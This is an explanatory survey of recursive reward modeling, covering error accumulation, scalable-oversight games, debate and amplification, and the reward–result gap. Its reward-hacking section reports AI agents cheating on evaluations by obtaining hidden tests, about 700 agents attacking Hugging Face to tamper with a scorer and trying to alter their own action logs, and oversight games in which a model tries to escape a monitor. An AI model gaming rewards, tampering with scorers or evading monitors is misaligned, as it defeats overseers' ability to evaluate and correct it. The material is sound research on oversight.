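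In the proof, the user asks the model for the state of a long computation at step i. The user can work out the right answer by asking the model about step i − 1 and carrying out one easy step. The questions stay short even if the computation is very long, since the step number 2¹⁰⁰ has only 31 digits. But each answer depends on the answers about earlier steps, so a trained network that made one mistake in a million steps would go wrong long before step 2¹⁰⁰.

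In the comments on Vika's post, Christiano called the analogy loose because real training does not produce optimal agents. In the hospital example, a less than optimal assistant may object to the plan for ambulances but miss that the ventilators would lose power. The user then correctly judges that the ambulance problem is not serious enough to reject the plan and approves it, so the reward model learns to give high reward to plans that leave ventilators without power.

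The user also differs from a polynomial-time program. Polynomial time describes how effort grows with the size of a problem, so a task can take polynomial time and still be too long for a person to finish, such as sorting a trillion records. A program also applies the same correct test every time, whereas a user may get tired or find a false objection convincing. The analogy explains how judging a single objection could replace examining the whole plan, but it gives no estimate of how often that would work with real agents and users.

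### Induction and accumulating errors

Leike and colleagues suggest an argument for a sequence of agents that is similar to mathematical induction, which proves a statement for every natural number by showing that it holds for 1 and that whenever it holds for one number, it holds for the next. The user can judge the first agent, A₁, without help, so reward modeling produces an aligned A₁. If Aₖ₋₁ is aligned, its help makes the user's feedback good enough to produce an aligned Aₖ. Every agent in the sequence is then aligned, including those whose work the user could not judge alone.

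An agent can be slightly misaligned, whereas a mathematical statement is either true or false of a number. Leike and colleagues therefore make their argument conditional on reward modeling producing aligned agents and on the errors that accumulate from one agent to the next staying within some bound. They call it an important open question whether a small mistake by Aₖ₋₁ leads to a larger one in the training of Aₖ.

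A simple model illustrates what is at stake. Suppose that training each agent introduces a new error of 1%, and that each agent also inherits c times the error of the one before:

eₖ = 1% + c × eₖ₋₁

The first agent has an error of 1%. If c is 0.5, the error levels off just below 2%. If c is 1, the eighth agent has an error of 8%, and the error keeps growing with each later agent. If c is 1.5, the eighth agent has an error of about 49%. In this model, the induction argument works only if c is below 1, so that each agent passes on less error than it received.

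Leike and colleagues hoped to make the training correct itself. They suggested using groups of agents instead of one, and training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. If an assistant misses a fault 10% of the time, three assistants that err independently will all miss it only 0.1% of the time, but three that learned from the same data and share a blind spot may still all miss it 10% of the time. OpenAI researchers later ran into compounding errors when they trained models to summarize whole books.

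The argument also requires the agents to be trained in order, with A₁ finished and reliable before A₂ depends on it. Leike and colleagues thought joint training might work better in practice, but A₁ would then keep changing while its reports shape A₂, so the user could not verify A₁ once and then rely on it to train A₂.

### Measuring a chain of overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to quantify this kind of chain in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). They considered a process in which a trusted model oversees a stronger, untrusted one. If the oversight succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. They named recursive reward modeling among the methods that share this goal.

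*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* first models single steps of oversight as games between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the overseer, acting as judge, picks a side. In Mafia, villagers try to identify the player who is secretly eliminating them. In Backdoor Code, the opponent hides a malfunction in a program, and the overseer has to notice it. In Wargames, one model plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company, and another plays the monitor trying to stop it.

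The researchers ran these games with up to 14 language models and gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. The chance that an overseer rated G beats an opponent rated H is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins 1 game in 11. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, which they measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes.

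In Debate, more capable models were generally better judges but about equally good debaters, though on one of the four sets of questions neither role improved much. The results for Backdoor Code were less encouraging, because ability helped the opponent more than the overseer. Stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked, though they were no better at hiding a working one.

Engels and colleagues calculated a chain's chance of success by multiplying the chances of success at each step, because a single failure lets an untrusted model become the next overseer. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success, the whole chain has about a 60% chance. But dividing a large gap in ability into more steps makes each step easier, so the best number of steps depends on the game.

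Suppose an overseer beats an equally able opponent 10 times out of 11, which is a 400-point advantage, and that a point of general ability is worth the same in both roles. The target model is 800 points more able than the first overseer. The formula then gives these chances:

| Steps | Gap in ability at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
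| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Oversight works best with four steps here, but it still fails two times in three. Extra steps help only because the overseer has an advantage over an equally able opponent. Engels and colleagues proved that a single step is always best if there is no such advantage and ability helps both roles equally. The advantage is a rough counterpart of Assumption 2, since it measures how much easier it is to catch a bad result than to produce one that escapes notice.

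Using the ratings they had measured, the researchers estimated how often the best chain would succeed when the target is 400 points more able than the first overseer. The estimate was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is only slightly above the 50% that a judge would get by picking a side at random. Success generally fell as the gap in ability grew, and in Debate it approached 50%.

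These figures are extrapolations. The 14 models spanned only 274 points on Chatbot Arena, so no two were 400 points apart. Engels and colleagues simulated single steps, not a full chain, and multiplied the results as if the steps were independent. They acknowledged that dependencies between real steps could make errors compound or shrink. The opponents were deceptive only because the researchers had prompted them to be. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

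The games also differ from recursive reward modeling because the overseers worked without a human user, and nobody trained the opponents on the overseers' verdicts. In reward modeling, a wrong verdict is one label among thousands. If an assistant causes the user to mislabel 10% of pairs at random, the correct labels still outnumber the wrong ones, and the reward model can learn the right preference. Wrong labels that share a cause do more harm, such as when users prefer tidy programs with hidden faults.

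## Comparison with amplification, debate and imitation

Recursive reward modeling was one of three related proposals from 2018 for training AI systems on work that people cannot judge alone. Researchers at OpenAI published the other two, iterated amplification and debate. All three give a person help from AI systems but use that help differently. The differences are easier to see with an example question from Leike and colleagues, "How many pineapples are there in Denmark?"

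### Imitating an expert's reasoning

An expert who does not know how many pineapples are in storage in Denmark can estimate the number from easier questions. Leike and colleagues suggest asking how many people live in Denmark, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year, and how long pineapples stay in storage. If the answers are 6 million people, one pineapple and two weeks, then Danes eat 6 million pineapples a year and about 230,000 are in storage at any time.

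In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) turned this kind of reasoning into a training method. An expert splits a question into subquestions, copies of the agent answer them, and the expert combines the answers. The agent then learns to give the combined answer without the intermediate steps.

At first the agent answers at random, so it can learn only from questions that the expert can answer alone. Once it can answer those, the expert can use its answers to solve slightly harder questions, which the agent then learns to answer too. At each stage, the expert working with several copies of the agent is a little more capable than the agent alone. If all goes well, the final agent gives roughly the answers that an enormous team of copies of the expert would give.

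A second model learns to imitate how the expert chooses subquestions and combines answers, then generates most of the training data, so the expert does not have to take part in every example. Learning to imitate the expert takes fewer examples than learning to answer the questions, because splitting up a question is easier than answering it.

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five artificial problems. In one, the agent had to work out where an item would end up if the same shuffle of 64 items were repeated up to 64 times. To find where 40 shuffles take an item, one can ask where 20 take it, and then where 20 more take it from there. The agent learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. Training on correct answers required tens of millions of them, while amplification required tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem.

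A hand-written program took the expert's role in these experiments, and the researchers chose problems that a program could split up. The method depends most on the assumption that people can split up real tasks, and the researchers acknowledged that their results do not show whether this is true.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two copies of a model to argue against each other in a zero-sum debate. Each gives an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information.

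Suppose a debater, Alice, says that Denmark has 230,000 pineapples. Her opponent, Bob, says 6 million, because each of the 6 million Danes eats one a year. Alice replies that Bob has counted a whole year's supply, although a pineapple keeps for only about two weeks. The judge can see that this is a good objection without making their own estimate. Nobody has to discuss Denmark's population, because Alice and Bob agree on it. A debate follows a single line of argument, whereas a complete justification would have to cover every possible objection and reply.

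The judge should not stop the debate too early. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends a vacation in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Alice's objection would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason. Irving and colleagues want a debate to continue until one side gives up because it has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind.

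Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, telling the truth is the best way to win, and training should lead both debaters to do it. After training, the model can answer questions without an opponent. Irving and colleagues expected human judges to be too expensive for most training debates, so they suggested training a reward model to predict the judges' verdicts. Debate can therefore have the same weakness as reward modeling, since a debater may learn to exploit errors in the reward model.

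In principle, a short debate can settle a question that would take a huge amount of work to answer directly. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and how many fall in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two smaller counts must be wrong. Bob picks that half, Alice splits it again, and after about 30 rounds they are arguing about one number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

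But an honest Alice would need to know the correct counts, and for much larger ranges she might have no practical way to find them. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras identify a general version of this problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). The original theory of debate assumed that an honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. They design forms of debate in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number, even if a dishonest opponent uses exponentially many.

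Irving and colleagues tested debate in 2018 in one small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only the few pixels the debaters chose. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them, whereas a debater using words can make things up. Leike and colleagues called the results promising, but asked whether debate's central claim would hold for statements that are hard to check, and whether people could judge debaters more skilled than themselves at persuasion and deception.

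### Judging the result

In recursive reward modeling, the agent finds its own way to estimate the number of pineapples, without a demonstration from the user. It might multiply three guesses together, or add up import records and supermarket inventories. It then gives the user a number and an explanation. An assistant agent, trained earlier, reports whether the records support the explanation and whether the agent left out the pineapples in people's homes. The user uses these reports to compare two such answers, and the rest of the training works as in basic reward modeling.

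| | Imitating expert reasoning | Debate | Recursive reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person supplies | Subquestions and a way to combine the answers | A verdict on who won | Feedback on results |
| What gets divided | The question | The disagreement, until one claim remains | The evaluation |
| Where help comes from | Copies of the agent in training | An opponent | An agent trained on a simpler task |
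| Role of reasoning | The person provides it | The person judges the arguments | The person may comment on it but does not have to |
| Main assumption | People can split hard tasks into easier ones | Refuting a lie is easier than telling one | Judging a result is easier than producing it |

Recursive reward modeling can look a lot like debate. In Leike's example, an agent proposes a plan and an assistant with the opposite goal names the plan's largest weakness. Leike acknowledged the similarity in the comments on Vika's post, but said that recursive reward modeling keeps the user more closely involved, is not limited to text, and does not need every judgment to be pass or fail.

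The methods also give the helper different incentives. In amplification, the copy of the agent that answers the subquestion about storage has no stake in the final number. In a debate, Alice has a reason to exaggerate how quickly pineapples spoil if that would help her win, and the judge relies on Bob to correct her. An assistant in recursive reward modeling could be in either position, depending on what the user rewards it for.

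### The dispute over novelty

Wei Dai asked in the same comments whether recursive reward modeling was just a part of Paul Christiano's research agenda, noting that Christiano had already written a post suggesting that reward modeling could be applied recursively. Dai was glad that Christiano's ideas might get more resources, but disappointed that DeepMind would probably not offer a separate approach with its own chance of success.

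Leike replied that he was "not entirely sure" how recursive reward modeling and amplification were related. When his team developed recursive reward modeling, they thought of amplification as something quite different, which the paper called "imitating expert reasoning." He had since come to see amplification as a very broad framework that included debate, recursive reward modeling and even AlphaGo. He found it hard to say what the framework excluded, and passed the question to Christiano.

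Christiano defined iterated amplification as two alternating steps. An amplification step makes an agent more capable, for example by splitting a task among several copies of it. A distillation step then uses the stronger system to train a new, efficient agent. The hope is that both steps preserve alignment and that the amplified system is always smart enough to train the next agent. Recursive reward modeling fits this description because the user and the assistant together form the amplified system, and reward modeling is the distillation step.

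Christiano said he understood that DeepMind had arrived at the idea "mostly independently." He had meant iterated amplification mainly as a tool for analysis and did not want it to deprive other people of credit. His 2018 paper on amplification, published a month before the DeepMind paper, also mentions the idea briefly, suggesting that in many important applications researchers would learn a reward function from the expert working with copies of the agent, then train the agent to maximize it. Leike and colleagues cite that paper and call their method an instance of iterated amplification. They claim to add detail, especially about what could go wrong and how to fix it.

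So Dai was largely right that the basic idea was not new. His disappointment raises the more practical question of whether the three methods would fail for the same reasons. Christiano did not think debate fit his framework at first sight, but he and Irving believed, without having proved it, that the two were nearly equivalent and that "probably either they will both work or neither will." A project can also belong to more than one category, as OpenAI's 2021 work on summarizing books did.

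Recursive reward modeling can fail in at least one way that amplification by imitation can't, because an agent trained to score highly on a reward model can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Amplification by imitation trains the agent to copy answers instead, so there is no score to exploit, although the agent will copy any mistakes in the answers.

### Other ways to teach an agent

Leike and colleagues also considered methods in which nobody helps the person. The simplest is to have the agent imitate human behavior. This requires demonstrations from experts, whereas non-experts can often give feedback. A demonstration also leaves out much of the thinking behind it. Someone might solve a problem by noticing that it resembles one in another field, and an agent that sees only the person's actions would have trouble learning to do the same. Even a perfect imitator would be only about as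 good as the expert, though faster and more consistent. Leike and colleagues still thought imitators might be useful as research assistants.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behavior, but many reward functions can explain the same behavior. For example, a function that gives zero reward for everything is consistent with any behavior, because no action is better than another. Demonstrating a preference can also be an inefficient way to communicate it. A person who wants coffee at eight every morning can just ask for it, instead of making coffee at eight for several days while the agent watches.

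Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats the person as a teacher who knows the reward function, while the agent knows only how likely different reward functions are. Both try to maximize the person's reward. Leike and colleagues object that somebody still has to specify those likelihoods, which may be as hard as specifying a reward function. The theory also assumes that people can observe their own reward functions. If they could, they could write them down for the agent, which would solve most of the problem.

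A myopic agent tries to maximize only its immediate reward. This may make it safer, because it has no reason to give up reward now to carry out a harmful plan later. But it leaves the user to solve the credit assignment problem, which limits the agent's performance, and to foresee long-term harm.

Leike and colleagues saw a similar tradeoff in imitating expert reasoning. They thought imitation might produce agents that people could understand and trust more easily than those trained by recursive reward modeling. But it might not be competitive if the experts reasoned poorly, or if judging results was much easier than producing them.

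### Hubinger's analysis

Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined this tradeoff in more detail in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). For each proposal, he asked whether people would want a system that fully pursued its training objective (outer alignment) and whether training would produce such a system (inner alignment). He also asked whether developers could afford the training and whether the resulting system would be useful enough.

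To assess outer alignment, he imagined training each system perfectly, with unlimited data and computing power. An agent trained to imitate a person who consults the agent would then behave like a huge tree of people, in which one person answers a question by asking others, who ask others in turn. This tree is called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH." It could still go wrong if the people in it followed a bad procedure, but it contains only people, whom the developers can choose and instruct.

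Perfect recursive reward modeling leads to a tree in which people alternate with models. The top model is trained to do what a person rewards. That person relies on advice from a second model, which was trained on the rewards of a person advised by a third model, and so on. Predicting what the top model would do requires knowing how each of the other models behaves when it is trained to get high reward, and some of them might be deceptive. Hubinger called it "a very open question" whether the tree would be aligned.

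The main worry is that a reward for good results doesn't limit how the agent reaches them. In the Danish example, the user might prefer an answer because it cites a convincing inventory that the agent invented. Imitation gives the agent no incentive to invent one, because it trains the agent to reproduce the answer that the expert put together from the subquestions. Hubinger also worried that models trained to plan ahead might have goals for the final output of the whole tree and compete to influence it, instead of giving honest advice to the people above them.

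However, imitation does not fully control the agent's reasoning either. Christiano and colleagues point out that their agent learns only from questions and final answers, so it may solve a problem in a completely different way from the expert. The methods therefore differ in what they train the agent to produce, but neither guarantees what happens inside the neural network.

For that reason, Hubinger added a check to both methods, in which a person assisted by the model looks for signs of deception and trains the model to avoid them. Deception may be hard to detect directly, so he suggested checking instead whether the model is myopic. This could be harder with recursive reward modeling, because its agents are meant to plan over many steps. An overseer would have to check that an agent optimizes only for the current task, rather than only for the current step.

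The argument for recursive reward modeling is that the same freedom makes it more useful. It can find ideas no human would have thought of and learn strategies whose benefits appear only after many steps. A tree of people, however large, might be unable to reproduce a flash of insight. Feedback may also be easier to collect than demonstrations. A safer method that produced much weaker systems would not meet Leike and colleagues' aim of losing no performance.

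But an agent that is good at getting approval can seem more useful than it is. Hubinger notes that a bad idea might sound convincing and get a high score. The developers will notice if it fails as soon as someone tries it, but if the failure takes years to appear, they may believe the method is working well and keep using it.

### Testing debate as a source of reward labels

Both debate and recursive reward modeling need a helper that makes the judge's verdicts more accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested such a helper on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger language model proposed a solution and argued for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Unlike a debater in the 2018 debate proposal, the critic could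 agree, so it was closer to an assistant agent in recursive reward modeling.

Elasky and colleagues compared this setup with "consultancy," in which the first model argues for its solution and there is no critic. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot get a high score by approving everything, even if most solutions are correct. They also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often a judge had checked the solution itself.

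| Proposer and critic | Judge | Tasks | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked: without critic → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
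| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairings, where judges accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions without rejecting many more of the right ones. Accepting wrong solutions is the more important error to prevent in training, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the agent to produce more like it. The improvement partly depended on the wording of the instructions. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

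In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them. Assumption 2 describes this kind of gap, but the gap did not predict where the critic would help. The critic helped in the pairings where it could tell right from wrong solutions better than the judge could alone. In the two pairings with no improvement, the critic was about as good as the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of checking it. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues could not separate these explanations from general differences in ability.

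Further rounds of argument rarely changed the verdict. In the three successful pairings, judges who read only the opening statements agreed with judges who read the full debate 94% to 99% of the time, so for labeling answers, one good critique worked about as well as a debate.

In the successful pairings, the judges' scores were also within 3 points of the critic's own score. The judges may have been right mainly because the critic was right, and nobody had trained the critic to mislead them. Elasky and colleagues did not train any model on the judges' labels either. An agent trained on them might learn to produce the kinds of wrong solutions that the critic misses.

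## The research programme: obstacles, remedies and grounds for trust

If an agent learned to produce wrong solutions that its critic misses, it would be exploiting a flaw in its reward. Leike and colleagues listed such reward hacking among five obstacles they expected when reward modeling was applied to harder tasks. The other four were the amount of feedback a reward model needs, the range of situations the feedback covers, outcomes too harmful to allow even once, and agents whose behavior does not match the reward even when the reward is correct. The researchers thought any of the five could prevent reward modeling from scaling. They did not claim that the list was complete, and they offered ten remedies as ideas to investigate.

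### How much feedback, and on which situations

People can't give feedback on every possible situation, so a reward model has to generalize from the judgments they do give. The better it generalizes, the less feedback it needs. Leike and colleagues saw one reason to expect generalization to get easier. An agent that can act competently in the world may already have learned concepts such as fairness, cooperation and what other people believe. The user could then point the agent to these concepts instead of teaching them from scratch. But a network that generalizes differently from people may solve a task in a way nobody wanted, and more labels of the same kind may not correct this.

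The range of situations matters because a network's predictions are usually reliable only for inputs like those in its training data. A reward model also has to judge situations the agent has never been in. For example, if a cleaning robot has never opened the supply closet, its reward model needs to rate opening it highly, or the robot may never find the mop. The model should also give a low rating to pushing a full bucket down the stairs before the robot has tried it.

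Unfamiliar situations can confuse the policy as well as the reward model, but Leike and colleagues considered this less serious because further training can sometimes repair the policy if the reward model still works. Training with a wrong reward model only makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong thing. They knew of no principled solution. As a fallback, developers could detect unfamiliar inputs and hand control to a person, or widen the training data until it covers every relevant case.

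### Reward gaming and reward tampering

Leike and colleagues divide reward hacking into gaming and tampering. In reward gaming, the agent leaves the reward function or reward model unchanged but exploits a mistake in it, as the CoastRunners boat did. A cleaning robot that sweeps dirt under the rug is also gaming its reward. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward. It can interfere with any part of that process, including the user's feedback, the observations that the reward model scores, the code that runs the model, and the computer memory that stores the result. For example, the cleaning robot might disable its camera.

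Reward gaming and reward tampering need different fixes. If an agent sweeps dirt under the rug, a user who notices can teach the reward model to penalize that. But even a perfect reward model doesn't help if the agent can overwrite its output, so preventing tampering means protecting the software, the hardware and the feedback.

In principle, a better reward model can always fix gaming, but Leike and colleagues called the question of whether this would work in practice "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling." One danger is inputs altered to fool neural networks. An agent usually cannot feed arbitrary images to its reward model, but it may achieve the same effect by arranging objects in front of the camera. The user must also distinguish loopholes from creative solutions such as AlphaGo's famous move, which may look just as strange at first.

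More capable agents can be better at gaming their reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes experiments in which larger networks earned more of the proxy reward they were trained on but less of the true reward. In a traffic simulation, agents that could choose their actions more precisely earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward. This is a particular problem for recursive reward modeling because each new agent takes on a harder task than the last, so a reward model accurate enough for A₁ might not be accurate enough for A₃.

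Leike and colleagues were less sure that tampering would matter. They gave the example of Super Mario World, where a bug lets players run their own code from inside the game. An agent could theoretically use the bug to give itself a higher score. They called such examples "somewhat contrived" and thought careful software design might prevent tampering in practice.

Two reports from 2026 provide evidence from less artificial settings. In June, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that a task forbids. In some cases, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. This is closer to gaming than to tampering,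 because the model exploited weaknesses in the test without changing how METR scored it.

The second report describes how OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation in July attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 agents joined the attack. The attack grew out of a joint effort to fool or tamper with the evaluation's automated scorer, and seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by stealing the answers. The agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, because they wrongly expected the scorer to check those records. Altering the information a scorer uses would be tampering in the 2018 proposal's sense.

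Tampering is harder to dismiss as contrived after the Hugging Face incident, because nobody had planted a loophole to see whether an agent would use it. Leike and colleagues' point about software design holds up better, since OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and failed. However, the scorer was part of an evaluation, not a reward model trained on a user's feedback. METR did not investigate earlier incidents during training, so its report does not establish how the agents learned to behave this way. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the records, and described those agents as often unreliable.

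### Outcomes to avoid even once

Researchers can restart a simulation when an agent fails, but real tasks have outcomes that an agent must avoid altogether. Leike and colleagues give the examples of a personal assistant writing an unacceptable email, a robot injuring someone nearby and a cooking robot using poisonous ingredients. An assistant with a 1 in 100,000 chance of writing such an email each time will write about ten of them in a million emails.

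The agent has to learn that something is unsafe without trying it, and to stay safe when its surroundings change or someone deliberately gives it misleading inputs. A reward model that correctly gives a poisoned meal a low reward meets neither requirement if the agent consults it only after serving the meal.

### The reward–result gap

An agent can also behave badly when its reward model is correct. Leike and colleagues call this problem the reward–result gap. They define the gap as the difference between the reward model and the reward function the agent seems to be optimizing, which a perfect inverse reinforcement learning method would infer from the agent's policy.

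The gap has many possible causes. Rewards may be so rare that the agent hardly ever finds one, or they may be badly shaped or the wrong size for the learning algorithm. Poor settings may stall training, or the agent may explore too little. After training, a change in the environment or an adversary's inputs may cause the policy to behave badly.

A small example shows how too little exploration creates a gap. An agent starts in a state that pays 1 point per step for as long as it stays there. Another state, five steps away, pays 10 points per step, and the agent earns nothing on the way. With a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are:

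stay: 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

go: 0.9⁵ × 10 / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 59

The reward model assigns exactly these rewards, as the user intends. But an agent that starts collecting points at once and never explores does not discover the better state, so it gets a return of 10 instead of 59. More feedback from the user would not help, because the reward model already rates the distant state correctly.

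Leike and colleagues note that even a Bayes-optimal agent can have this problem. Such an agent assigns a probability to each way the world might work and chooses the actions with the highest expected return. Leike and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that if the agent's initial beliefs are bad enough, it can get stuck in any loop that provides some reward. They called one such set of beliefs a dogmatic prior.

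In the example, suppose the agent gives a 10% chance to the true rewards and a 90% chance to a world in which leaving means never getting any reward again. It then values leaving at 5.9 and staying at 10. Staying is the right choice given what it believes, but if it stays, it never gets the evidence that would correct its belief. It would leave only if it gave the true rewards more than about a 17% chance.

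*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the same problem and says that adding exploration can alleviate it. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. About one time in ten, the agent in the example would pick the true hypothesis and head for the better state.

A developer could instead change the reward, for example by adding a small bonus for each step in the right direction. Leike and colleagues accept that a reward model may need to compensate for a particular agent's shortcomings as well as capture what the user wants, for example by steering the agent away from unsafe states. But this makes the reward model harder to read as a statement of the user's intentions, because someone inspecting it would have to know which rewards the user cares about and which are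 there to help the agent learn.

### Why the gap is hard to measure

The definition of the gap assumes a perfect method for recovering a reward function from behavior. No such method exists, because an agent's behavior fits many reward functions. An observer who sees the agent stay put and assumes it is acting optimally can infer only that the distant state gives less than about 1.7 points per step. That reward might be 1 point, zero or a large negative number. The reward model assigns 10 points to the distant state, so there is a gap, but the agent's behavior does not determine its size.

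Further tests can narrow the range. If a developer places the agent one step from the distant state and it walks four steps back to its usual place, the apparent reward of the distant state must be below about 0.73. But this still assumes that the agent chooses rationally and knows its options. An agent that has never visited the distant state may not know that it gives a reward. Leike and colleagues cite work showing that a person's reward function cannot be inferred without assumptions about the person's rationality, and the same difficulty applies to an agent.

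Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call the reward function recovered from a system's behavior its behavioral objective. They note that even a bottle cap arguably has one. A function that gives a reward of 1 for doing whatever a bottle cap does, and 0 for anything else, fits the cap's behavior perfectly but does not explain it. A behavioral objective therefore need not correspond to any goal inside the system.

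Hubinger and colleagues focused mainly on systems that have an internal goal. A neural network might learn to search through possible actions for those that score well on an objective of its own. If this objective differs from the training objective, the difference can produce a reward–result gap. A gap can also arise without any such objective, as with the agent that stays put because it has never explored.

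Researchers usually judge a learned reward function by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues including Leike and Legg, explains why this can mislead them. If the agent behaves badly, the reward function may be fine and the training may have failed. If the agent behaves well, the reward function may still be wrong. For example, a user might like restaurant X best, Y second and Z least, while the reward function ranks them X, Z, Y. The agent picks X, as the user wants, so the mistake shows only when X closes and the agent goes to Z.

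Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC that compares two reward functions directly, without training an agent. It first removes differences due to potential-based shaping, since these do not change which policy is best. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two functions' rewards over a broad sample of possible steps:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Equivalent reward functions have a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0, and exactly opposed ones have a correlation of −1 and a distance of 1. Gleave and colleagues proved that if the distance is small and the sample covers the relevant situations, the best policy for one reward function also does well under the other.

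EPIC can help researchers tell whether a reward model is at fault, at least when they know the true reward function. It does not let them measure the reward–result gap, because they would first have to recover a reward function from the agent's behavior, which brings back the ambiguity. EPIC's guarantee also covers only the best policies, whereas the gap often arises because training failed to find them.

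Researchers have since applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models trained on human feedback. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) reports that the recovered rewards capture the training objectives, but that more than one reward fits the models' behavior. *Learning from Failures* (2025) aims for more accurate and stable results by giving failures special attention. *IR³* (2026) examines what training changed by mixing one response from the trained model with several from the original model, then training a network to score the trained model's response highest. With one response from each model, this is again the Bradley–Terry formula. The scores can suggest what training rewarded, but *IR³* acknowledges that other reward functions could have produced the same model.

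### Comparison with goal misgeneralization

Later researchers studied a related failure called goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The reward function was correct, because it rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin.

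Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays capable in a new environment but gets little reward because it appears to optimize something else. This requires training that is varied enough to teach robust skills and that contains a proxy, such as reaching the end of the level, which usually coincides with the real goal, such as getting the coin. The failure became much less common when they placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels.

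Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that a failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is still capable of achieving the intended goal. In one of their examples, an agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order and learned to follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that used the wrong order, the agent kept following it and received negative rewards. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. They did not count this as goal misgeneralization because the agent was no longer capable of achieving the goal.

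The reward–result gap is a broader concept than goal misgeneralization. It includes the agent that gets stuck, the one that competently follows the wrong bot, and the one that never finds the higher-reward state even though its environment hasn't changed since training. That last agent gets a reward of 10 when it could get 59, so a developer who knows what is possible can see during training that something is wrong. The CoinRun agent collects the coin in training as intended, so a developer can't tell from its score that anything is wrong. Goal misgeneralization is therefore best understood as one cause of the gap that is easy to miss.

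The boundary between training and use is not always clear, as another of Shah and colleagues' experiments shows. An agent earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were left. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping more was always better. Once it became skilled, it usually cut down every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before learning to leave some standing. Its own progress had put it in an unfamiliar situation. The same could happen to an agent trained by reward modeling, since the policy and the reward model learn together.

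In both papers, the researchers supplied the correct reward. With reward modeling, a network has to learn the reward too, so the same confusion can occur in either the reward model or the policy. If every clip of CoinRun shows the coin at the end of the level, the user's choices are consistent with wanting either one. The reward model may learn to reward reaching the end, in which case the agent faithfully pursues a mistaken reward. Or the reward model may correctly reward the coin while the policy learns to run to the end, which is a reward–result gap. A developer could tell these cases apart by checking how the reward model scores a level with the coin somewhere else.

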